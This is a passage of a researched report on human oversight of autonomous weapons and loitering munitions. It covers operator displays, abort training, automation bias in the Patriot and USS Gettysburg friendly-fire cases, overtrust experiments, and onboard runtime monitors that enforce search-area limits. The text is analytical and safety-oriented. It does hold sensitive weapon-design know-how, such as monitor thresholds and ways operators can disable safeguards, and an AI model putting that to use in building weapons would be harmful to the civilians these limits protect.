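Removing the number altogether may not be the best solution. Puscas also cites studies in which people performed better when told how uncertain a system was, including when they had to take over from it. A label such as "resembles a launcher; not tested in snow" would warn operators about a known weakness without implying precision the software lacks.

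### Too much detail and too little

When the score can't settle the matter, an operator may not have time to review everything else a display could show. AeroVironment's *AV_Halo Command* (2025) advertises a display that can manage hundreds or thousands of targets at once, with alerts and timelines. At 5 seconds each, an operator would need 83 minutes to judge 1,000 targets, so either the software has to filter what it shows or the operator has to skip most of it.

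Shield AI's *Vision Systems* describes software that shows operators a prioritised list of detections instead of raw video, which saves them from searching hours of footage of empty sea. But if the software misses people sheltering under trees, they don't appear on the list, so the operator has no reason to look there. A force can reduce this risk by keeping the raw video one tap away and having the operator look at the wider scene before approving an attack.

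Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose using two thresholds to decide which cases a person reviews. Software accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. They find that beyond some point, more human review brings little benefit. Their framework is meant for uses such as fraud detection and medical triage. In the valley, an upper threshold of 0.9 would let the weapon attack about 50 lorries without review. For weapons, it would be safer to let the software reject weak matches and have a person review all the others.

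Good displays also depend on finding out what operators need. Puscas reports that drone operators on reconnaissance missions wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where the mission required while software handled the aircraft's movements. But many specialists doubt that a simple screen makes a weapon less complex, because it may only hide the complexity.

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, though it was climbing. Puscas blames an overly complex and inadequate display. The ship's system had recorded the altitudes correctly, but the crew had to compare successive readings to work out the trend. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would have been simpler and more useful.

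How much detail the screen should show depends partly on how much time the operator has. While a munition circles, the operator has time to open a second camera view or check a detected object's earlier movements. Once the munition dives, the screen should show little more than the target, anyone near it, the time left to abort and the abort button.

### Explanations that arrive too late

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make software's outputs understandable to people. Puscas distinguishes explanations, which describe afterwards why the software produced a result, from transparency, which shows what the software is doing now.

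One popular method, LIME, changes parts of an input and records how the output changes. Given a picture of a lorry, it might cover one area after another and find that the score falls most when the long tubes are hidden. This could have helped the sergeant who suspected that the tubes were drainpipes, but she would have had only twenty seconds to read the explanation, decide whether the tubes were a good reason for the score, and look at the men unloading them.

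An explanation can also make a wrong choice more convincing. "Long tubes on a flatbed" sounds like a good reason to identify a launcher, and an operator in a hurry may accept it without checking. Puscas adds that the explanation method LIME is sometimes unreliable, that many explanation methods make sense mainly to machine-learning experts, and that reading explanations can increase workload in intense combat.

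These methods are more useful when nobody has to act within seconds. Trainers could use them to teach operators that the software confuses drainpipes with launch tubes, and investigators could use them after a strike. During an attack, operators probably benefit more from a brief warning that needs no interpretation, such as "people within 50 metres".

Better explanations could even make a moral crumple zone more likely. Puscas warns that if a system were fully transparent, its operator might bear the whole burden of an error.

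### Practising the abort

Operators need training even when the display is good. Puscas quotes a US Army engineering psychologist who concluded that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ignorance of the weapon and ignorance of its surroundings as separate failures. Live video can show operators more of the surroundings, but only training can teach them when the software tends to be wrong.

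The soldiers at Fort Hood took a five-day course with AeroVironment's instructors. Ashley reports that they learned to set up, arm and program the munition for flight and strike missions, but doesn't mention drills in calling off an attack. Cross found the controls easy to learn because they resembled those of the surveillance drones he had flown. ASDNews also presents the tablet interface shared by AeroVironment's munitions as a way to shorten training. Familiar controls save time, but Puscas warns that operators also carry over old habits. A delay that may only lose a picture with a surveillance drone can kill people with a munition.

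Practising a late abort with live munitions is expensive if each failure destroys one. The SkyStriker has a parachute, so crews can recover and reuse the munition, and the Switchblade's tablet has a built-in training simulator. AeroVironment also offers virtual and augmented reality tools for weapons training and mission rehearsal, according to Defense and Munitions' *AeroVironment expands AV_Halo unified software platform with CORTEX and MENTOR*.

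The content of training matters more than the equipment. An operator who has practised only successful strikes has never had to decide that the software was mistaken. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which covers human oversight of automated decisions in general, recommends training people on cases where the machine is known to be wrong.

A course could include 40 simulated dives, 12 of which the trainee should stop because an ambulance or a surrendering soldier appears 15, 10, 5 or 3 seconds before impact. Instructors would record how late she could still abort and how many lawful attacks she stopped by mistake. If she reliably succeeded at 10 seconds but not at 5, her commander could set the munition to show her its target at least 10 seconds before impact, or assign her only to weapons that attack only after approval.

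The result would apply only to the software she had practised with. Puscas notes that systems that keep learning may develop differently in operations than in training, so operators need further training at set intervals. After an update, the drainpipes may no longer fool the software, but something else might, and she would need to repeat the dives with the software's new mistakes.

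## Why supervisors miss errors or defer to the machine

Trainees practising simulated dives know that some of the targets will be wrong, but an operator on an ordinary shift may see hundreds of correct proposals before a wrong one appears, and by then may have stopped looking closely. Air-defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s, so much of the evidence from real operations comes from them. Psychologists have also begun to measure how readily people follow a machine's advice about whom to attack.

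### Three levels of situational awareness

In 1995 the American engineer Mica Endsley divided situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who notices that a munition has turned towards a lorry has reached the first level. She reaches the second if she realises that the tubes on the lorry are drainpipes, and the third if she foresees that a bus will be alongside the lorry when the munition hits.

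When a machine is usually right, its supervisors' attention drifts, so perception suffers first. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes an email from an American general who wanted to know how to keep air-defence crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, the US Army psychologist whose remark about poorly trained crews Puscas quotes, considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant through long periods when nothing unusual happens. People also miss rare things more often than common ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

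Supervisors can lose track of a situation because watching a drone, unlike steering it, doesn't force them to keep working out what is around it. They can go on believing that a road is empty long after refugees have reached it. Endsley and Kiris tested this effect in 1995 with a navigation task. People who had relied on an automated adviser took longer to make decisions after it failed, and the researchers attributed the delay mainly to the shift from active to passive thinking.

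To anticipate what a weapon will do, the operator also has to know how its software behaves and which mode it is in. An operator who takes over therefore has to rebuild all three levels, often within seconds. The operator in the earlier example saved the ambulance with a second to spare. If she had needed 5 more seconds to work out which road she was looking at, the drone would have hit the ambulance.

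### Following bad advice and missing what the machine leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It produces two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for instance by approving an attack on a lorry because the software labels it a launcher. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For instance, if the display normally flags people near a target but shows none this time, she may assume nobody is there.

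A second look at the proposed target can catch an error of commission. Catching an error of omission is harder, because the operator has to search for something the screen hasn't prompted her to look for. An approval button helps with this only if she uses the pause to search.

Better software can make both errors more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons asked states to reduce automation bias as far as possible. Kahn and colleagues argue that the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, can do just as much harm. This is when people reject a machine's advice although the machine is more reliable than they are.

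Their example is the USS Vincennes. By their account, its combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. If Puscas is right to blame the display, the crew misread the system rather than distrusting it, so the case is doubtful evidence of aversion.

### How the Patriot came to fire by itself

The Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

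Hawley, who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built in the early 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are easier to confuse. So when it entered service in 1984, the army's guidance told crews not to use automatic mode.

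In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The army was delighted with the results, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut training and staffed the system with less experienced crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper urging caution and describing the known problems of supervising automation, but by his account it had no effect.

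### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber. Both crew members died. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the battery itself appeared to be under attack. The crew had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They could not see the aircraft. The control station's screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review.

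The main safeguard was "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a battery sends a coded radio signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically. A missing reply may mean an enemy aircraft or a friendly one with broken equipment. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the battery's crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within their rules. The crew had made an error of commission, but someone unfamiliar with the system might have done the same on the same evidence.

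Commanders then wanted another check before any further launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the ballistic missile should have been and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

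The director's mistake was on Endsley's third level. He did not foresee what his order would do, because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The new safeguard gave him a chance to prevent a launch, but it also turned a routine order to get ready into an order to fire. An army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

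The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) published a short summary of its classified inquiry, which identified three shortfalls:

- The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Air-defence units did not share a common picture, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- The Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

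The third shortfall suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amount to only about one in every 20,000 flights, but they were 18 per cent of the Patriots' eleven engagements. The share was this high because real targets were rare, as in the valley with only ten launchers.

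The board also judged eight of the nine Patriot engagements against missiles successful and the ninth probably successful. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, told the Los Angeles Times that the rules of engagement were at fault. American and British aircraft controlled the skies, so almost anything flying was friendly. Coyle argued that if the Patriot couldn't tell an aircraft from a missile, it needed much stricter rules. Such rules would have saved the F/A-18 only if they had also covered targets classified as ballistic missiles.

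### What the army changed afterwards

After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, barred them from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot engagements when he wrote in 2017.

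The army accepted that the system could be wrong and added checks to the engagement process. It included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

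The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all, though he supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, where a hesitant crew could let missiles through. Each may be right about a different case. More control would have helped the tactical director if it had included a way to prepare the launchers without firing. It would have done little for the crew that fired on the Tornado, who had a minute to decide and were looking at the wrong icon on their display.

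Hawley had warned the army beforehand, which gives him a reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. Still, a member of the army's investigating team who read his 1992 paper told him it had predicted everything that happened. Neither source gives the number of false alarms that crews recognised and rejected, so the two shootdowns show that deferring to the machine can kill, but not how often crews deferred.

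### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 jets from the Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. The jets were returning from strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The missile aimed at the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

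The ship had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and so had Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was down, and the Navy's investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports. The watch also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

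This looks like an error of omission. A sailor who trusts the equipment will take the lack of a friendly reply to mean danger, when the equipment may only be broken. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators criticised crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and not voicing concerns.

But the captain decided to fire. The investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known, and found that he had low situational awareness, which his team could not help him regain. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. This was therefore a case of human control, and having a person in the loop did not prevent the attack.

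Many of the causes were unrelated to automation. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Nobody had fully approved the air-defence plan or sent it to every unit. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that sailors who might have challenged the captain didn't do so firmly enough. For almost five minutes after a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire.

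Software did contribute. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other kinds of ship, and TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting its ships' combat software. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Many of the investigation's conclusions are blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how the Navy divided responsibility between the captain, the crew and the equipment.

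The Patriot's software misclassified two tracks, and the army had taught its crews to trust its classifications. The Gettysburg's crew had contrary evidence and more people who could have spoken up. A rule that a person must approve every shot would have changed the 2003 F/A-18 case, but the Gettysburg's crew already followed that rule.

### A robot that gave random advice

Real shootdowns are too rare and too complicated to show how often people defer to the machine, so researchers have run experiments. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two, one with 135 people in a university laboratory and one with 423 people online.

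In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean killing children. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random.

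When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a talkative humanoid disagreed and 65 per cent when the robot was a plain machine that displayed text.

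Participants showed some judgement in deferring to the robot. They did so more often when they felt unsure, and they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. But they never learned whether an answer had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Crews that can't find out what their weapons hit would have the same problem.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people think before they receive advice might reduce overtrust. This could suit weapons that can circle while the operator decides. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it.

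### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

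People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after receiving the AI's advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence in AI. But they counted switches to both right and wrong answers, so their results show how much people relied on the advice and are only indirect evidence of whether they relied on it too much.

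Describing the AI as extensively tested made people only about 2 percentage points more likely to switch their answer. Their own skill mattered more. People who got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, as a sensible user should.

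The paper's finding on aversion is less secure. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice, and describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But the number of cadet trials, 516, almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with them, cadets who kept a correct answer would be counted as averse, and the true rate would be much lower.

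The difference between the groups on wrong advice probably holds despite this problem, because cadets started with more correct answers to lose. But military training may not have caused it, since the cadets had volunteered for the survey, took it three years after the civilians, and had a stronger background in AI.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had known their adviser for much longer. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30, 28 changed it again after the adviser recommended protecting civilians.

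The dilemma had no correct answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. The equal results suggest that some of what people call automation bias is ordinary willingness to take advice. But with only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Do students and online volunteers predict trained crews?

These samples may overstate the problem of errors of commission. In the practice rounds, members of the public in Horowitz and Kahn's study identified only 2.65 of 5 aircraft correctly on average, little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. An experienced crew member has more knowledge to weigh against the machine's advice, and the cadets' results are consistent with this.

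Training can also make deference worse. The Patriot crews were professionals whom the army had taught to trust the system, whereas West Point teaches its cadets to match their trust to a system's proven accuracy. How much a force's operators defer depends on what their instructors reward, which a survey of students cannot show.

The experiments probably understate errors of omission or miss them altogether. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and could not measure them. Participants had no time to get bored, and wrong advice came about as often as right advice, so they were often reminded to pay attention. An operator on a real watch might wait weeks for the system to make one mistake.

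Airline pilots are a better comparison. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots missed about half of the automation failures that triggered no alert. Some later remembered supporting evidence that had not been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Airline pilots face no enemy trying to falsify their instrument readings, however, and a pilot who misses a failure endangers himself as well as others.

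Taking the machine away for a while may not restore an operator's independence either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 study, found that people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its errors without its help. A force that tests its operators without the software should therefore use operators who have not recently spent months working with it.

### When deferring is the right choice

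People also misidentify targets on their own. In the third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board examined, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, covers the airliners that missile crews shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than its operator, deferring to it may save lives.

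The argument is sound as far as average accuracy goes. Suppose a person correctly identifies a share *p* of vehicles as launchers or lorries, the machine a share *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

*q*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

If the person is right 80 per cent of the time and the machine 95 per cent, the machine is right in 83 per cent of disagreements. An operator who wanted only to be right as often as possible should always follow it. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, where the robot was right half the time and people 72 per cent, the robot was right in only 28 per cent of disagreements. Always deferring can therefore be sensible when the machine is more accurate than the operator and disastrous when it is less accurate.

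But the two possible mistakes rarely do equal harm. With the same accuracy for launchers and lorries, different rules give these results:

| Rule | Lorries attacked, per 1,000 | Launchers spared, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides alone | 200 | 200 |
| The person always follows the machine | 50 | 50 |
| The weapon attacks only if both identify a launcher | 10 | 240 |

Requiring the person and the machine to agree before an attack cuts wrongful attacks to a fifth of the rate for the machine alone, even though the person is much less accurate than the machine. It also lets nearly a quarter of the launchers escape. A force hunting lorries and launchers on a road may accept that, but Hawley still sees a place for automatic mode because a ship's crew facing real missiles cannot.

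All of this depends on the operator and the machine making independent errors. If the operator looks only at the machine's icon, her judgement adds nothing and the third rule gives the same result as the second. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond the icon and a missing IFF reply. An operator who has her own video, or a report from someone near the target, can be a useful check even on a machine that identifies targets better than she does.

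### A test for a particular weapon

General experiments cannot establish whether the supervisor of a particular weapon prevents mistaken attacks. A force could find out by putting its own trained crews in a simulator and comparing how the machine alone, the crew alone and the two together perform on the same targets. If the crew and machine together attack as many wrong targets as the machine alone, the supervisor isn't reducing the number of mistaken attacks.

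Testers would have to plant both kinds of error. In some cases the software would propose a wrong target, and in others it would fail to warn of people nearby or fail to report a fault in its own sensors, as happened on the Gettysburg. Shifts would have to last as long as real ones and include a realistic mix of targets, with errors about as rare as in operations.

Endsley developed a way to measure awareness directly. Testers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator where the weapon is, what it is tracking and what it will do next. The operator's answers would show which level of awareness has failed. An operator who doesn't know where the weapon is needs a different remedy from one who is unaware only that it is in automatic mode.

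Showing that crews rarely miss errors takes a large number of planted errors. If crews caught all of 60, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 planted errors without a miss. If one decision in every hundred contained a planted error, that would require 30,000 decisions, spread over many crews and weeks. A force that can't run a test that long could plant errors more often, but its operators would then be more alert during the test than in war.

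Hawley's reports of repeated mistakes in the Patriot's software tests suggest that even a small trial can expose a serious weakness if it departs from its script. Testers should count the correct attacks that crews stop as well as the planted errors they catch, since a crew that vetoed everything would catch every error. With both counts, a commander could see how many wrongful attacks the crew prevents and how many real targets it lets escape.

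## Limits and automatic monitors built into the weapon

When supervisors miss too many errors or have no link to the weapon, a force can still restrict what the weapon can do. The person who activates it sets limits, such as a search area and a time window, and onboard software enforces them without a radio link. Schraagen calls this "bounded autonomy", in which people set the tasks, target parameters and constraints beforehand and the weapon acts on its own only within them. Verdiesen considers armed forces' existing controls sufficient to limit where and for how long a weapon operates. It is less clear how well such limits protect people inside the permitted area.

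### How limits reduce what a commander must foresee

In the six-hour search example, the chance that civilians would arrive unexpectedly was about 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a one-hour search. If the risk is the same everywhere in the valley, searching a quarter of it for one hour would carry a risk of about 0.75 per cent. But six consecutive one-hour searches bring the total back to 17 per cent unless somebody looks for civilians before each launch. A time limit helps mainly because someone must then make a new decision using newer information.

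A smaller area can also make the weapon's identifications more reliable. In the valley where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles were launchers, about 15 per cent of the software's flags were right. If intelligence narrows the search to a wood with 5 launchers and 20 lorries, the same software will flag 4 or 5 launchers and 1 lorry, and about 80 per cent of its flags will be right. Schraagen warns that large search areas endanger more bystanders where people live, and that broad classes of target produce more false matches.

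A limit on target type helps most if the permitted targets are military objects wherever they are found. A commander who allows attacks on lorries has to foresee who will be driving them throughout the weapon's search. Allowing attacks on battle tanks requires much less foresight, although a tank's crew may be trying to surrender.

Capping the number of attacks limits the damage without making any single attack more accurate. In the large valley, a cap of two attacks would cut the average number of lorries a reusable drone hits from about 50 to 1.7, but each attack would still have an 85 per cent chance of hitting a lorry.

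Automatic disarming limits the danger a munition poses after its search ends. If the munition reliably disarms itself, the commander who uses it doesn't have to foresee who will come near it later. A Hague convention of 1907 already required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed.

### A rule, a measurement, a comparison and a response

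A runtime monitor is software that enforces such limits while the weapon operates. For a munition with an approved search area, it works in four steps:

1. The rule is that the munition must stay inside the area.
2. Several times a second, the monitor reads the munition's position, speed and heading.
3. It compares the distance to the border with the distance the munition needs to turn away.
4. If the margin is nearly used up, it overrides the main software and turns the munition back. If that fails, it disarms the warhead.

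The third step is harder than it looks, because a monitor that waits until the munition crosses the border acts too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall, but nothing can now stop it from doing so. For a munition flying straight at the border, the monitor has to act at a distance of roughly

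speed² ÷ sideways acceleration + speed × delay + position error

With a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, a delay of 1 second and a position error of 20 metres, this distance is 220 metres at a speed of 40 metres per second and 740 metres at 80. The aim point needs a similar rule, because the munition could stay inside the area until the last moment and still dive at something just across the border.

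Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which an automatic monitor saved an aircraft that a human supervisor could not. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the jet's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had a clear view, a working radio link and the authority to give the order, but his calls did not stop the descent.

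But the ground is an unusually easy hazard to monitor, because it doesn't move and the F-16 carries a digital map of it. No such map exists of where civilians will be at a given time.

Monitors also make mistakes. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by an aircraft's automatic crash-avoidance system would probably lead pilots to switch it off, which they can do. After tests with pilots, the designers made the system intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. A weapon's monitor can usually act earlier, because an unnecessary abort may only mean flying another circuit. Still, a crew that loses many good attacks to unnecessary aborts will want to disable the monitor, and an operator who can switch it off can remove its limits at any time.

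Designers also have to decide what happens when a sensor fails. The F-16's system stays inactive if equipment it depends on has failed, since a wrong manoeuvre could fly the jet into the ground. A weapon's monitor needs the opposite default and should block an attack when it can't establish the weapon's position. A plausibility check could detect some false satellite signals. For example, it could flag a reported position that jumps three kilometres in a second while the weapon's motion sensors register only 40 metres.

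### Why the monitor should be simple and separate

A simple monitor, such as a position check, is easier to verify because engineers can prove it works without having to understand how the targeting software reaches its decisions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof doesn't get harder as the main software grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when that software changes. This would ease part of the problem that Schipper found in the Netherlands, where a software update triggers no new review. The proof would still hold for the position check after an update, but it would give no assurance about the target recognition.

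*Certified Control* (2021), on autonomous vehicles, treats a monitor as trustworthy only if engineers isolate it properly and its check is enough to ensure safety. On a munition, isolation could mean giving the monitor its own processor, power supply and navigation sensor, and a switch that keeps the warhead unarmed unless the monitor closes it. Without isolation, one crash could disable both the targeting software and its safeguard. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a classic design of this kind guarantees safety only while the backup controller and the module that decides when to switch to it both run correctly.

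A second copy of the targeting software would make a poor monitor. Copies of learned software tend to share the same faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours combining different algorithms or types of sensor. If the software mistakes 5 per cent of lorries for launchers, an identical copy will make the same mistakes. Two recognisers with that error rate but fully independent errors would both be wrong about only 1 lorry in 400. The rate of shared errors for real pairs would be somewhere in between, partly because an enemy can try to fool both. Devitt describes how cardboard cut-outs of wheels could cause a sensor to report a truck with 95 per cent confidence.

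A monitor has to be simple, which limits what it can check. It can compare two sets of coordinates with a little geometry, but to check whether the people beside a vehicle are civilians, it would need image recognition at least as complicated as the software it supervises, and would then need to be monitored itself.

### The Glass Box: from values to tests

Runtime checks can work without knowledge of a controller's internal logic. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* for a design that treats both the main controller and its backup as black boxes. In a case study on groups of F-16s, the checks prevented collisions even though the neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

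The Glass Box method extends this approach from collisions to legal and moral values. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, divide it into two stages. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. Each link has the form "X counts as Y in context C". In mortgage-advice software, for example, entering only personal data that the tax agency already holds might count as respecting the customer's privacy. In the observation stage, people or programs test whether the system meets the requirements. A failed test shows which norm the system broke and which value is at stake, without anyone having to examine the software's internal workings.

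Verdiesen adapted the method to drones and autonomous weapons because manufacturers often keep their software secret and the people overseeing these systems may lack the training to read the code. She also applied norms to the operators, such as a requirement to get approval for the flight. Her worked example uses an unarmed surveillance drone because some of the researchers did not want to work on a weapon. The drone has to stay in its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an area where an enemy might jam it. After the flight, staff compare its path with the coordinates of these areas and note any violation in the debrief.

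The example assumes that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight, so the method can report a violation but not prevent one. An on-board monitor could run the same position test in flight and turn the drone back if it failed. The two work well together because the Glass Box identifies which tests matter and why, and the monitor adds a response to each. The monitor could also log the results for an outside body to review.

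### One hierarchy that works and one that breaks

The limits for a munition that may search the valley until noon could include a 70-metre margin, which allows for a 50-metre blast and a 20-metre position error.

| Level | Approved area | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Lawfulness | Lawfulness |
| Norm | Attack only inside the area the commander assessed and approved | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
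| Requirement | The aim point is at least 70 metres inside the border | Fewer than three people are within 50 metres of the target |
| Test | Compare the aim point's coordinates with the border | Count the people the camera detects |

The area limit loses little of its meaning when it is turned into a position test that the weapon can run. The commander assessed only this valley, and only until noon, so an attack has to stay within those bounds to be lawful. Passing the test before noon shows that the attack is inside the assessed area, though that alone doesn't make it lawful. The same coordinates wouldn't show that the assessment covers an attack tomorrow, because it will have expired.

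In the proportionality column, the step from the norm to a requirement fails. The camera misses people indoors and can't reliably distinguish farmers from soldiers. No sensor on the munition measures the military advantage, which is large if the launcher is about to fire on a town and small if it has no rockets. Even with perfect information about both the civilian harm and the military advantage, there is no accepted formula for how much harm a given advantage justifies. Devitt notes that the law requires commanders to judge for themselves what is proportionate, while courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done. A limit that blocks attacks at three people would therefore permit an attack that kills two civilians to destroy an empty launcher, and forbid one that kills three and saves hundreds.

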